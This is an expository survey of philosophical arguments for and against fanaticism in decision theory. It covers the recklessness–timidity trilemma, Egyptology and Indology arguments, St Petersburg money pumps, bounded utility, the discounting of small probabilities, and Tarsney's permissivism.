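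The chain can continue past seven tosses. After 333, the chance of winning is below one in 10¹⁰⁰ and the prize is nearly 2 × 10¹⁰⁰ lives, much like a finite version of Dyson's Wager. But the chain gets that far only if there is always a prize good enough to justify another toss. The donor with a ceiling on her utility stops once she can save 1,000 people for certain, because that is worth 0.5 to her and a coin toss for any number of people is worth less.

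Beckstead and Thomas describe a series of gambles that are harder to justify refusing than a coin toss, which halves the chance of success. God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and cuts its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket that gives 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with a probability of less than 1 in 10²¹, and dies that night.

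Each trade looks good, but the last ticket looks much worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value such prospects must have at least one of three unwelcome features:

- **Recklessness:** the theory implies fanaticism or something very close to it.
- **Timidity:** however strictly we define a slight drop in probability, there is some payoff and some slight drop in its probability that no increase in the payoff can make up for.
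- **Intransitivity:** the theory's ranking of prospects is not transitive.

The proof starts with any sure payoff. If a theory is not timid, some slightly less likely payoff is better, and another, slightly less likely still, is better than that one. Finitely many such steps bring the probability down to any positive level we choose. If "better than" is transitive, the last prospect is better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

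Few people defend intransitivity, partly because of money pumps, so the choice is usually between recklessness and timidity. The donor with a ceiling is timid. Once she can save a million lives for certain, she would not accept a 0.1% lower chance of success even to save a trillion. Wilkinson concedes that some people will find timidity easier to accept than fanaticism.

He therefore adds a dilemma for them, based on *Scale Independence*, the principle that multiplying every payoff in two prospects by the same number should not change which is better. The donor with a ceiling violates this principle because she prefers a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people to saving one for certain, but prefers saving 1,000 for certain to a 1% chance of saving a million. A theory can respect Scale Independence without being fanatical only if there are two probabilities, as close together as we like, such that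 no prize at the lower one, however large, is better than a trivial prize at the higher one.

Wilkinson thinks both options are absurd. He asks why it should matter whether we compare single lives or thousands if every life counts equally. The donor can answer that she counts every life equally but cares more about making sure a reasonable number of people survive than about the average result of a gamble. Wilkinson's other arguments challenge that answer more directly.

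### What happened in ancient Egypt

Philosophers have long used ancient Egypt to criticize the view that the world is better the higher the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. On that view, whether it is good to have a child depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Derek Parfit and others thought this absurd, since nothing we do now affects them.

Beckstead and Thomas apply similar reasoning to risk. Suppose that an Egyptian priest once drew one of 100 numbered stones, and that 100 additional people lived happy lives if the number was below 100. Nobody knows which stone it was. Two programmes today happen to depend on the same number. This table shows how many happy lives each would add, alone and together with the Egyptians:

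| | Stones 1 to 99 | Stone 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Large programme | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Small programme | 0 | 100 |
| Egypt | 100 | 0 |
| Large programme and Egypt | 1,000,100 | 0 |
| Small programme and Egypt | 100 | 100 |

The large programme is clearly better than the small one, since it is more likely to help and would help more people. If Egypt is irrelevant, the large programme must still be better when we count the Egyptians. But then a 99% chance of 1,000,100 happy lives is better than 100 for certain. This is the kind of trade the devil offers. A similar case supports every other step in the chain, so fanaticism follows.

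The argument relies on *Separability*, the principle that adding the same unaffected events to two prospects never changes which is better. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, shows that this principle conflicts with stochastic dominance if all that matters is the number of happy lives. His example is a version of the St Petersburg gamble, in which the prize doubles with every toss of a coin:

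1. Lottery W creates two happy lives if a coin first lands heads on the first toss, four if on the second, eight if on the third, and so on.
2. Lotteries X and Y have the same odds as W but always pay one life less: one, three, seven and so on. W stochastically dominates both.
3. By Separability, two copies of W, one here and one in a distant galaxy, are therefore better than X here and Y there.
4. Now link X and Y with an extra coin. On heads, X creates one life and Y creates twice W's number minus one. On tails, they swap. Each lottery still has the odds given in step 2.
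5. Together, X and Y now always create exactly twice as many lives as W, so they cannot be worse than two copies of W.

This contradiction depends on a lottery with infinitely many possible results, while the example with the priest has only two. Russell grants that the argument for fanaticism would still work if Separability held only for prospects with finitely many results, but he doubts that we can justify this restriction. If what happened in Egypt is irrelevant because we can't affect it, the number of things that might have happened there should make no difference.

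Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* instead restricts Separability to cases where the unaffected events are statistically independent of the outcomes of both options. This avoids Russell's contradiction, because a copy of W that depends on the same coin is not independent of W. It also rules out the example with the priest, whose stone determines the results of both programmes. Wilkinson therefore needs another argument for fanaticism, which he bases on a theorem by the philosopher Christian Tarsney.

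Suppose you are deeply uncertain how good or bad life in ancient Egypt was, and you compare the total value of the world under each option in Dyson's Wager, with a finite prize. The bednets make the difference to reaching any given level of total value only if the rest of the world falls short of it by no more than the value of one life. The research can make up a far larger shortfall, but it rarely succeeds. If your uncertainty covers a wide enough range, a shortfall that small is even less likely than successful research. The research then gives you a better chance of reaching every level, so it stochastically dominates the bednets. If independent events in Egypt can't affect the ranking, the research must also be better when you leave Egypt out.

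The uncertainty has to be enormous. When the choice is between a one-in-a-million chance and one sure life, it must range over something like a million lives' worth of value, and for Dyson's Wager, something like 10¹⁰⁰ lives' worth. Nobody is that unsure about Egypt, but the argument only requires that someone could be, because the principle covers every independent background, including imaginary ones.

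Wilkinson appeals to another principle to justify the restriction. Suppose that, whatever happened in Egypt, you would face the same two options with some fixed amount added to every outcome, and you would always rank them the same way. Then you should rank them that way before you find out what happened. This principle seems reasonable, but together with stochastic dominance it implies almost every verdict of expected value theory, which is more than he needs. It rules out the square-root donor's caution about a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people, as well as the refusal of extreme long shots. Anyone who finds her caution reasonable has a reason to reject the principle.

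### What more research would show

In Wilkinson's earlier paper, the argument he finds most persuasive concerns the Indus Valley Civilisation, a Bronze Age society about which we know even less than about ancient Egypt. He calls it the Indology Objection, after the study of India's history and culture. Suppose you reject fanaticism and think the positronium research is no better than the bednets, however large its finite prize. The argument has three premises:

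1. **Stochastic dominance.** If you are uncertain enough about the value of life in the Indus Valley, the research comes out better once you include that value in the total.
2. **Background Independence.** Adding a known, fixed amount of value to every outcome doesn't change the ranking. If you spent years digging and learned exactly how good life there was, you would again judge the research no better than the bednets.
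3. **Negative Reflection.** If you would judge the research no better whatever you learned, you should judge it no better now. The name is Russell's.

The first premise implies that the research is better now, while the other two imply that it isn't. Wilkinson concludes that you should stop rejecting fanaticism. It would be strange to need years of excavation to reach a verdict you can already predict.

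Russell replies that the premises can't all be true, because stochastic dominance and Negative Reflection together imply that fanaticism is false. If fanaticism is true, some gambles, like W, are better than any prize they can pay. Suppose two such gambles use separate coins, and the second is a slightly improved version of the first. Whatever prize the second pays, you would rather have the first gamble, still unplayed. Negative Reflection then implies that the second gamble is no better than the first, but the second stochastically dominates the first and so must be better.

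Negative Reflection also has trouble with a single coin toss. Suppose you think that neither a wilderness hike nor a one-person show is better than the other, and that adding a free sticker to the hike wouldn't change this. Compare two gambles:

- Heads, you take the hike and get a sticker. Tails, you see the show.
- Heads, you see the show. Tails, you take the hike.

Both gambles offer an equal chance of the hike and the show, so the one with the sticker is better. But if the coin lands heads, you will compare a hike and a sticker with a show, and if it lands tails, a show with a hike. Either way, you won't think the gamble with the sticker turned out better. Russell considers this a smaller problem because it arises only if some outcomes can't be ranked against each other.

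Wilkinson's later principle could replace Negative Reflection here. It applies because each possible discovery about the Indus Valley leaves you with the same two options, with a fixed amount added to both. It doesn't apply to Russell's two gambles or to the sticker. But the repaired argument has the same drawback as the one about Egypt, since it also rules out moderate caution about risk.

### The same chances for every person

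In 2026 Tarsney set out an argument that starts from the prospects of individuals. Its main premise, *Anteriority*, is that two prospects are equally good if each possible person has the same chance of existing, and the same chance of each level of welfare, under both. The argument also assumes transitivity, and that one prospect is better than another if every possible outcome of the first is better than every possible outcome of the second. Finally, it assumes that adding enough happy people can make any outcome better than any other. Someone who thinks that no amount of happiness can outweigh certain kinds of suffering would reject this last assumption.

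Suppose you could have a good outcome for certain, and the alternative is a poor outcome with a 1% chance of something better. Suppose also that 1,000 additional happy people would be enough to make the poor outcome better than the good one. Now imagine 100 groups of 1,000 possible people, and an urn with 100 numbered balls:

1. In the first lottery, ball 1 creates the first group, ball 2 creates the second, and so on. Every draw adds 1,000 happy people to the poor outcome, so every possible result is better than the good outcome. The lottery is therefore better too.
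2. In the second lottery, ball 1 creates all 100 groups and the other 99 balls create nobody.
3. Each possible person has a 1% chance of existing in either lottery, so Anteriority makes the two equally good.
4. A 1% chance of 100,000 additional people is therefore better than the good outcome for certain.

With a million groups and a million balls, the same reasoning favours a one-in-a-million chance of a billion additional people. The reasoning applies to any probability, however small.

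In *A St Petersburg Paradox for Risky Welfare Aggregation*, Goodsell (2020) argues that we must reject Anteriority because it too conflicts with stochastic dominance. In his example, God tosses a coin until it lands tails, then presses a red or a blue button at random. The blue button will create 2ⁿ people on Saturn, where *n* is the number of tosses. You must choose which button will also create 2ⁿ people on Jupiter.

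If you choose red, somebody will exist whichever button God presses. There is a 50% chance of two people, a 25% chance of four, a 12.5% chance of eight, and so on. If you choose blue, the chances are the same except that the 50% chance of two people is replaced by a 50% chance of nobody. If their lives are good, red stochastically dominates blue. But your choice makes no difference to any possible person's chance of existing, so Anteriority implies that the two choices are equally good. The case also weakens the arguments about Egypt, because your best choice on Jupiter depends on what someone has already arranged on Saturn.

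The argument for fanaticism needs only finitely many possible people, so a defender could restrict Anteriority to such cases. Goodsell shows that even the restricted principle can cause trouble if there is no limit to how good a life can be. Suppose Ann and Bob each have a 50% chance of welfare 2, a 25% chance of 4, a 12.5% chance of 8, and so on. If their fortunes always match, their combined welfare is 4, 8, 16 and so on, with those probabilities. If exactly one of them always gets 2, their combined welfare can be 6, 10, 18 and so on, with the same probabilities. Each person's chances are the same in both cases, but anyone who adds up welfare will rank the second higher.

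Tarsney admits that such restrictions would save the argument, but he isn't persuaded by it. Anteriority depends on identifying the same person across different possible futures, and he doubts that there is any morally important fact about who is the same person as whom. He also offers a case with no infinite gambles, called Great Escape. A black hole will destroy all life on Earth in fifty years. Humanity can build one of two spacecraft to carry a few people to another star. Design 1 works only if one theory of physics is true, and Design 2 only if a rival theory is. Scientists consider the theories equally likely. If the first is true, the universe almost certainly contains millions of other civilisations, while if the second is true, we are probably alone.

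Neither design gives any particular person a better chance of a good life. But Design 2 makes it very likely that intelligent life will survive somewhere, whichever theory is true, while Design 1 risks leaving none. Tarsney thinks it is reasonable to prefer Design 2, even if it requires a small extra tax on everyone. If he is right, it is reasonable to care about the chance that the world as a whole turns out well enough, which Anteriority excludes from consideration. The same concern would justify refusing many long shots.

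The case also counts against Wilkinson's restricted Separability. The other civilisations are not independent of which spacecraft works, so the principle doesn't apply to them directly. But it still nearly commits us to maximising expected value, which favours Design 1 if Design 2 costs more and both would save equally good futures. A defender of either principle can reply that saving humanity is worth just as much in a crowded universe as in an empty one. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether this is true.

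### Rescuing people from two islands

Suppose 1,000 people are drowning, and you can either save one of them, chosen at random, or take a 1% chance of saving them all. Carlsmith points out that the first option gives each person a 0.1% chance of living and the second gives each a 1% chance. All of them would want you to take the gamble.

Kowalczyk, in *Saving Fanaticism*, extends this reasoning to cases in which you know who is where. A volcano threatens two islands, and you have the only rescue boat. You can certainly reach the small island, where one person lives. Four people live on the large island, but you have only a one-in-three chance of reaching it. Kowalczyk argues that you should consider the large island the better choice:

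1. Suppose first that you don't know who is on which island, and every arrangement of the five people is equally likely. Going to the small island gives each person a 3 in 15 chance of rescue, and going to the large one gives each a 4 in 15 chance. It is better if everyone has a greater chance.
2. It doesn't matter who survives, only how many. Whatever the state of the sea, each choice saves as many people as it would if you knew where everyone was, so knowing this doesn't change how good the choices are.
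3. By transitivity, the large island is still the better choice when you know who lives where.

The argument works for any numbers, as long as the large island offers more expected survivors. With enough people there, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of reaching it would be better than certainly saving a village. This is fanaticism limited to rescues in which every death is equally bad. The argument concerns which result is better, and Kowalczyk doesn't claim that you would be obliged to go.

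Because the claim is narrower, the argument can appeal to people who reject fanaticism elsewhere. Someone who ignores tiny chances in their own life could still prefer a larger chance of rescue to a smaller one. Kowalczyk's premises are even compatible with a view that always gives priority to avoiding the worst outcomes for individuals. A person who mainly wants somebody to survive might still steer for the small island, but when nobody knows who is where, that choice makes each of the five people less likely to live.

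These premises also contradict each other when infinitely many people are in danger. Kowalczyk imagines an infinite row of people and two plans for saving them. Each plan has a 1/3 chance of saving one person, a 2/9 chance of saving two, a 4/27 chance of saving four, and so on. The first plan always starts with the first person in the row. The second skips everyone up to a certain point and saves the people just after it. Everyone has a better chance of being saved under the first plan, but both plans have the same probability of saving any given number of people.

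Kowalczyk replies that our idea of "better" may not settle such cases. He compares this to asking whether there are fewer square numbers than whole numbers. The squares are only some of the whole numbers, yet we can pair each whole number with its own square. Mathematicians can extend "fewer" to infinite collections in several ways that all agree about finite ones. Similarly, different extensions of "better" could disagree about the infinite row but agree about the islands. This would protect the argument if the competing extensions are equally good. Tarsney would not accept that, since he thinks comparing outcomes person by person is a mistake even in finite cases.

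Kowalczyk also thinks it can be reasonable to resist a particular long shot even if fanaticism is true. He imagines a reliable expert who tells you that a small donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives. This amounts to 1.25 expected lives, slightly better than saving one person for certain. But if the expert's estimate could be off by 1 in 100 quadrillion, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25 lives, so you couldn't be confident that the donation was the better choice. In Dyson's Wager, an error of that size would be 10⁸³ times the probability.

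## Bounding utility or ignoring small probabilities

Gambles like Russell's lottery W also provide a more direct argument against fanaticism. The original *St Petersburg gamble*, which the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli introduced, pays $2 if a fair coin first lands tails on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. Each possible prize adds $1 to the expected winnings, since the player has a half chance of $2, a quarter chance of $4, and so on, so the expected winnings are infinite. Someone who maximizes expected money should therefore pay any price for a ticket, although half of all players win only $2.

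His cousin Daniel solved the puzzle by treating utility as the logarithm of the winnings, which makes a ticket worth exactly $4. But in 1934 Karl Menger pointed out that larger prizes bring the puzzle back. Suppose the prizes are $4, $16, $256, $65,536 and so on, each the square of the one before. Their logarithms double with every toss, so the expected utility is infinite again. Any utility function without an upper limit gives some list of prizes infinite expected utility.

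Beckstead and Thomas show that fanatics face this puzzle even if they don't maximize expected utility. A fanatic prefers an even chance of enough happy years to one happy year for certain. Suppose three years is enough. The fanatic must also prefer a 1 in 4 chance of some larger number to three years for certain, and 13 might be enough. A 1 in 8 chance of 105 years is then better than 13 years for certain, a 1 in 16 chance of 1,681 years is better than 105, and so on without end.

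All these prizes can be combined into one gamble on a coin tossed until it lands tails. Tails on the first toss gives three years, tails on the second gives 13, and so on. The fanatic prefers this gamble to a certain 105 years, because it includes a 1 in 16 chance of 1,681 years, which the fanatic already preferred. The same reasoning applies to every other prize, so the fanatic thinks the gamble is better than anything it could give. This is odd, and it can also leave the fanatic worse off.

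### A money pump for fanatics

Tarsney has built a money pump out of such gambles. There are two coins, a blue one and a green one, and three tickets that pay in happy years:

| First tails on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green ticket | 3 | 13 | 105 | 1,681 |
| Blue ticket | 13 | 105 | 1,681 | 53,793 |
| Deluxe blue ticket | 105 | 1,681 | 53,793 | 3,442,753 |

You must choose one of the blue tickets, which both depend on the same tosses of the blue coin. The deluxe ticket pays more however the coin lands, but it has a catch. Once you have seen what you won, someone will offer to exchange your prize for a green ticket, whose coin nobody has tossed yet. If you are a fanatic, you reason as follows:

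1. Suppose I take the deluxe ticket and win 53,793 years. The green ticket offers a 1 in 64 chance of 3,442,753 years, which I like better, along with all its other prizes. I would make the exchange.
2. The same would happen whatever I won, since I prefer an unplayed green ticket to any fixed number of years.
3. Taking the deluxe ticket therefore means ending up with a green one.
4. The ordinary blue ticket has the same odds as the green one and better prizes, so I should take that.

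You end up with the ordinary blue ticket, but you would have been better off, however the blue coin landed, if you had taken the deluxe ticket and kept your winnings. In a matching example with years of misery, someone who would accept any loss to avoid a tiny risk of a large enough loss also ends up worse off than they had to be.

The fanatic could plan to take the deluxe ticket and keep the prize, and then stick to that plan. Tarsney doubts that this is rational. Holding yourself to a plan makes sense when you expect to be tempted or confused, but the fanatic will be thinking clearly later and will prefer the green ticket. It is unclear why the earlier preference should overrule the later one.

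He thinks the fanatic does better to accept the loss. Perhaps no rational person can avoid every dominated result when there are infinitely many possible prizes. If good arguments require fanatical preferences, then being unable to commit yourself in advance is bad luck, like being unable to read minds. Tarsney would be open to this reply if he found the arguments for fanaticism convincing.

Beckstead and Thomas argue that, given one further plausible principle, a fanatic must prefer any chance, however small, of facing a generalized St Petersburg gamble to any guaranteed finite payoff. So the fanatic can't set these gambles aside on the ground that such tickets are unlikely ever to be sold.

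Infinite payoffs cause similar trouble. If a one-in-a-trillion chance of some enormous number of happy years is better than a happy century for certain, then the same chance of living happily forever must be better too. Evidence that lowers the odds can change a fanatic's mind about a finite prize, but not about an infinite one unless it brings the probability down to zero. Beckstead and Thomas are unsure how much this would affect ordinary decisions. If buying cake and buying ice cream are equally likely to lead to an infinite payoff, the fanatic can choose between them in the usual way.

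### Putting a ceiling on utility

The money pump doesn't work on someone with bounded utility, because they never value a gamble more than every one of its prizes. The gamble's expected utility is a finite average of the prizes' utilities, and an average can't be higher than all the values that go into it.

Suppose that *t* additional happy years have a utility of *t*/(|*t*| + 100), where negative values of *t* stand for years of misery and |*t*| is the absolute value of *t*. A century of happiness has a utility of 0.5, and no amount of happiness reaches a utility of 1. If the St Petersburg gamble gives two happy years, four, eight and so on, it has the same expected utility as about six and a half happy years for certain.

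Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms allow unbounded utility as long as every lottery has finitely many prizes. Once St Petersburg gambles count as lotteries, unbounded utility conflicts with Continuity, which implies that some chance of playing the gamble is exactly as good as ten years for certain. But if the gamble has infinite expected utility, so does any chance of playing it, however small.

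Some economists wanted to bound utility for a simpler reason. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, quotes Robert Aumann's example of Paul, who has unbounded utility and can look forward to a long, happy and useful life. Because Paul's utility is unbounded, there must be some prize for which he would accept a gamble with a one-in-a-googol chance of winning and otherwise certain death. Aumann found this "about as hard to swallow as the idea of infinite utility".

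But the ceiling has strange effects on people who are close to it. Beckstead and Thomas describe two prospects that depend on a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First prospect | 10¹⁰ happy years | 1 hour of misery |
| Second prospect | 10⁸⁰ happy years | 2 hours of misery |

With the formula above, 10 billion happy years have a utility of about 0.99999999. Increasing them to 10⁸⁰ can add no more than 0.00000001. One more hour of misery lowers utility by about 0.0000011, over 100 times as much. So a person with this utility function picks the first prospect. They give up an even chance of 10⁸⁰ happy years to avoid an even chance of one more bad hour, and they can't justify this by pointing to tiny probabilities, since none are involved.

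If there is also a lower limit, people near it become reckless. Suppose 10 billion people will suffer for a year if a coin lands heads, and one person will have an enjoyable day if it lands tails. Someone close enough to the lower limit would accept 10⁸⁰ sufferers on heads in return for a second enjoyable day on tails. Beckstead and Thomas find this even less plausible than the extreme caution near the upper limit, since hardly anyone thinks suffering matters less as more people endure it.

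You can soften these effects by raising the ceiling, but then it gives you less protection. Bostrom's Pascal had a credence of one in 10 quadrillion that the mugger would keep his promise, and his wallet was worth one happy day. If we replace the 100 in the formula with a trillion, Pascal will give up at most 53 minutes of happiness, however much the mugger promises, so he keeps his wallet. With a quadrillion, he would give up as much as 36 days for a large enough promise, so he would hand the wallet over. The axioms give no reason to choose one number over the other.

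Bounded utility can also conflict with what is good for the people affected. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) shows that if the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's welfare, a person with bounded utility will sometimes choose prospects that are better for nobody and worse for some. Suppose a million people are in danger. One plan has a 51% chance of saving all of them and otherwise saves nobody. The other is certain to save half of them, chosen at random. Each person has a 51% chance of surviving under the first plan and a 50% chance under the second. But a donor whose utility from saving *n* lives is *n*/(*n* + 1,000) would choose the second, because its expected utility is about 0.998 and the first plan's is about 0.51.

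Many people would side with the donor. They would be glad to know that 500,000 people will survive, just as Tarsney wants to make sure that there is intelligent life somewhere in the universe. The square-root donor, whose utility has no ceiling, would also choose the second plan. So only someone who finds all caution about totals unreasonable should treat the example as an objection to the ceiling.

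### Ignoring small probabilities

Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested a different solution in a letter of 1714, which was that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have revived the idea. Smith argued in 2014 that practical decisions never require infinite precision, so there is always some probability small enough to neglect. Monton, who named the view "Nicolausian discounting" in 2019, worried that people who maximize expected utility could needlessly end up poor or close to death.

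A dialogue by Kosonen illustrates the worry. Satan offers Pascal a toss of a biased coin. If it lands heads, Satan will create an unimaginable number of happy planets. If it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer agony for fifty years, after which Satan will repeat the offer. There is time for 20 million tosses before the Earth becomes uninhabitable, but the chance of even one head in all those tosses is far below one in a googol. Pascal calculates that the planets are worth the risk and accepts. He and his descendants will almost certainly suffer for a billion years. Refusing is overwhelmingly likely to work out better, even over that whole period, so the common defense of maximizing expected utility, that it works out best in the long run, does not apply here.

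One proposal is that Pascal should ignore improbable *states*, the ways the world might be that settle how each option turns out. Suppose an engineer ignores every state with a probability below 1 in 10,000. A bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing this year, which would kill 1,000 people. Strengthening it would use up money that could save one life elsewhere. If she lists two states, "the bridge collapses" and "the bridge holds", strengthening it saves ten lives in expectation, so she does it.

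But the bridge has 1,000 bolts, and any of them could be the first to fail. If the engineer lists a separate state for each bolt, each state has a probability of 1 in 100,000. She now ignores them all and leaves the bridge as it is, even though listing the bolts separately hasn't changed the danger.

She could instead ignore improbable outcomes, and count every collapse that kills 1,000 people as the same outcome. This stops working if the number of deaths depends on which bolt fails. If the first bolt's failure would cause 1,000 deaths, the second's 1,001, and so on, every outcome is again improbable enough to ignore. Beckstead and Thomas give a simpler case, in which you will live for some random length of time between zero and one year. Every exact length has a probability of zero, so you would ignore every possible outcome.

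Yoaav Isaacs replied to Smith in 2016 that anyone who ignores small probabilities must either violate dominance or allow people to take arbitrarily large risks for very small rewards. Suppose an engineer ignores the failure of any single bolt in a bridge because it is so improbable. If the bridge had 100,000 bolts, she could ignore every way it might collapse, even if it were 99% likely to do so. And if two designs differed only in how many people would die when one particular bolt failed, she would have no reason to choose the safer one.

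In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) lists related objections. People who exclude a state no longer care how small the risk of it is or how bad the result would be. They will also refuse any bet on that state, even one that costs a penny and pays a fortune.

Defenders can improve the rule by having the engineer ignore the least probable states only until their total probability reaches some limit. With a limit of 0.01%, she can ignore only ten of the bolts, so she strengthens the bridge. But her decision still depends on how she divides up the states. With a limit of 1%, she ignores the collapse if "the bridge holds" is a single state. If she divides that state into 1,000 kinds of weather, they become the least probable states, and she no longer ignores the collapse.

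*Tail discounting* avoids this by ranking a prospect's possible outcomes from worst to best, then ignoring the worst 0.01% and the best 0.01% of the probability. The number of bolts makes no difference, because all the collapses are together at the bad end of the ranking and have a total probability of 1%, most of which counts. Someone who ignores the tails and otherwise maximizes expected money will value the original St Petersburg gamble at about $14. Beckstead and Thomas suggest using the ignored tails to break ties, so that the engineer still chooses the safer of two designs.

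The threshold is still awkward. A 0.0101% chance of saving one person counts, while a 0.0099% chance of saving 10⁸⁰ people can only break a tie. Tail discounters are also fanatical just above the threshold, since they would give up any sure payoff for a 0.0101% chance of a large enough one. Beckstead and Thomas mention that we could make the threshold vague, because it is also vague which long shots are unreasonable. That would remove the sudden jump but wouldn't help much with cases in the vague region.

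Tail discounters also violate Independence, which exposes them to a money pump. Suppose a lifeboat captain ignores the best and worst 1% of every prospect. There is a 40% chance of a storm tonight. If it comes, she can either save ten people for certain or take a 2% chance of saving 1,000.

1. If the storm comes, the captain will take the gamble. A 2% chance is above her threshold, and it saves 20 expected lives.
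2. Before the storm, the gamble gives her only a 0.8% chance of saving anyone (40% of 2%), which she ignores.
3. She would therefore pay a small fee now for a device that prevents her from taking the gamble.

The captain could have achieved the same result without paying the fee by saving the ten people when the time came. Kosonen considers money pumps based on Independence a difficult challenge for anyone who ignores small probabilities. This one can arise for a boat in a storm, without the gamble over infinitely many prizes that the fanatic's money pump requires.

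In *Know Your Way Out of St. Petersburg* (2024), Hong relies on knowledge instead of a threshold. On this view, we should act on what we know, which includes some things that aren't strictly certain. If you know that a fair coin won't land heads a thousand times in a row, you can leave out the prizes that depend on it and give the St Petersburg gamble a finite value. This seems closer to how people dismiss the mugger, since they would say they know he is lying. But it is hard to decide how much we know. If you know that your lottery ticket will lose, you presumably know the same about every other ticket, yet one of them will win.

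### Small differences in probability

Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* objects to fanatics because they take "actions that almost certainly won't work". That description also fits a person who votes in a national election, or a diplomat who lowers the risk of a war by one in a million. But the voter and the diplomat each slightly raise the probability of an outcome that is not itself improbable. The voter's candidate may have a 50% chance of winning anyway, and peace may be very likely.

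Tarsney argues that anyone who dislikes fanaticism about small probabilities should also dislike it about small changes in probability. If you wouldn't give up a sure benefit for a one-in-a-million chance of utopia, it would be strange to give it up to raise the chance of utopia from 50% to 50.0001%. A consistent opponent of fanaticism therefore needs a more general rule that some sure improvement is always better than a small enough shift in probability, whatever the starting probability.

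This rule sounds sensible, but it leads in a circle. A small example with three equally likely states is enough. Suppose you always prefer one additional unit of value in every state to a gain in only one of them, however large that gain is. Someone offers you a series of trades, each of which adds 1 everywhere and then subtracts 3 from a single state:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
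| At the start | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| After the first trade | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| After the second trade | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| After the third trade | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each trade gives up 3 units in one state for 1 more unit in every state. Under your rule, you accept every trade because you prefer the sure improvement. After three trades, you are back where you started, although you thought each one made things better. In Tarsney's 2023 version, each trade gives up 4 units instead of 3. The prospects are then (4, 4, 4), (1, 5, 5), (2, 2, 6) and (3, 3, 3), so the last is worse than the first in every state.

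The same thing happens with a million states and a million trades, so the example doesn't depend on a probability as large as one in three. It assumes that a better outcome for certain is preferable to a worse one, that every outcome could be at least slightly better, and that preferences shouldn't go in circles. Some people would reject the second assumption. If only suffering matters, a world without suffering can't get any better. Most opponents of fanaticism would find it easier to reject the third and allow circular preferences. Someone who ignores only differences with probabilities below one in 10¹⁵ need not have a circle shorter than 10¹⁵ steps, and nobody could live long enough to exploit it. Tarsney grants this but still considers circular preferences a very serious drawback.

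The circle resembles an old objection to ignoring small risks. A person who accepts a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster 500,000 times has a 99% chance of disaster, even if each risk looked too small to worry about.

People who use bounded utility or tail discounting avoid this cycle because they refuse at least one of the trades. Suppose your utility from *x* units is *x*/(*x* + 1). The four prospects then have expected utilities of 0.75, 0.70, 0.72 and 0.75, so you refuse the first trade. Suppose instead that you ignore the best third and the worst third of each prospect, so that only the middle number counts. You then value the prospects at 3, 4, 2 and 3, so you make the first trade and refuse the second. In both cases, you turn down a sure improvement to keep a gain in just one state.

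With smaller probabilities, that means backing a long shot. Take the donor whose utility from *n* lives is *n*/(*n* + 1,000), and let *n* be the number of people who will ever live. That number will be a trillion unless a catastrophe, which has a one-in-a-million chance of happening, limits it to 1,000. The donor can either remove the risk or ensure that 1,000 additional people live whether or not the catastrophe happens. Without a catastrophe, utility is already so close to its upper bound that 1,000 more people add almost nothing. Removing the risk therefore adds about three times as much expected utility as adding the people, and it would still do so if the risk were one in a trillion.

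Beckstead and Thomas describe an even odder choice. The people of a utopia have good records of an equally happy past, but they can't rule out a conspiracy theory that an earlier generation forged the records to hide terrible suffering. They can either benefit everyone alive if the records are true, or benefit a few people if the conspiracy theory is true. If utility has a ceiling, they may have to choose the second, because if the records are true, the world is already so good that further benefits add very little utility. Their decision then depends on a theory they think is almost certainly false.

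Tail discounters still accept long shots that affect the middle of the range of outcomes. If human extinction has a probability of 50%, it isn't in either tail, so a tail discounter who otherwise maximizes expected value will give up as much as any fanatic to lower that probability to 49.9999%. Cibinel argues that discounters can avoid fanatical choices only by having cyclic preferences.

A person can refuse all such trades by accepting that drawback. A *quantile discounter* compares two prospects percentile by percentile and picks the one that does better at nearly all of them, ignoring how much better the other does at the rest. With a threshold of one third, this person makes all three trades in the table.

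### Leaving the choice open

Tarsney concludes that rationality requires neither fanaticism nor its opposite. In his 2026 version of this *permissivism*, the blue and green coins rule out preferences that are fanatical at every level of value, and the circle rules out preferences that oppose every long shot. Between those limits, a rational person may have any bounded utility function that rises with value. They may also have no settled preference between some long shots and some sure things.

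Unsettled preferences usually create a money pump of their own. In Russell's example, you prefer neither the hike nor the show to the other, even if the hike comes with a free sticker. You could trade the hike and the sticker for a ticket to the show, then trade the ticket for the hike alone, losing the sticker for nothing. Tarsney replies that your preferences allow the second trade but don't require it. When you make the first trade, you can decide not to accept the hike later without the sticker.

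The same policy works in his 2023 series of trades. Suppose your only settled preference at the start is for (4, 4, 4) over (3, 3, 3), and each choice you make settles another. You trade (4, 4, 4) for (1, 5, 5), then (1, 5, 5) for (2, 2, 6). You have now ranked (2, 2, 6) at least as high as (4, 4, 4), and therefore above (3, 3, 3), so you refuse the last trade, for (3, 3, 3). You have preferred sure improvements for as long as you could without ending up worse off.

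A person who leans the other way can behave almost like a fanatic. They take the deluxe blue ticket when offered it, but there must be some possible prize they might keep rather than exchange for a green ticket. They don't need to decide in advance which one, whereas a person with bounded utility has already made that decision by choosing a ceiling.

Tarsney's limits slightly favour expected value. For any finite list of options, some permitted set of preferences ranks them exactly as expected value does, but no permitted set can always favour the sure improvement, because doing so can produce a circle among as few as three or four prospects. People who share Aumann's reaction think it would be irrational for Paul to bet his life on a one-in-a-googol chance, but a permissivist can say only that he is free to refuse.

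The most practical complaint is that permissivism gives too little guidance. Suppose two people have the same evidence as the diplomat and care about the same things. One takes the job and the other becomes a doctor, and as far as these limits go, both may have chosen rationally. Tarsney admits this is a worry, but thinks that uncertainty about the parts of the world we can't affect often leaves much less room for choice than the theory seems to allow.

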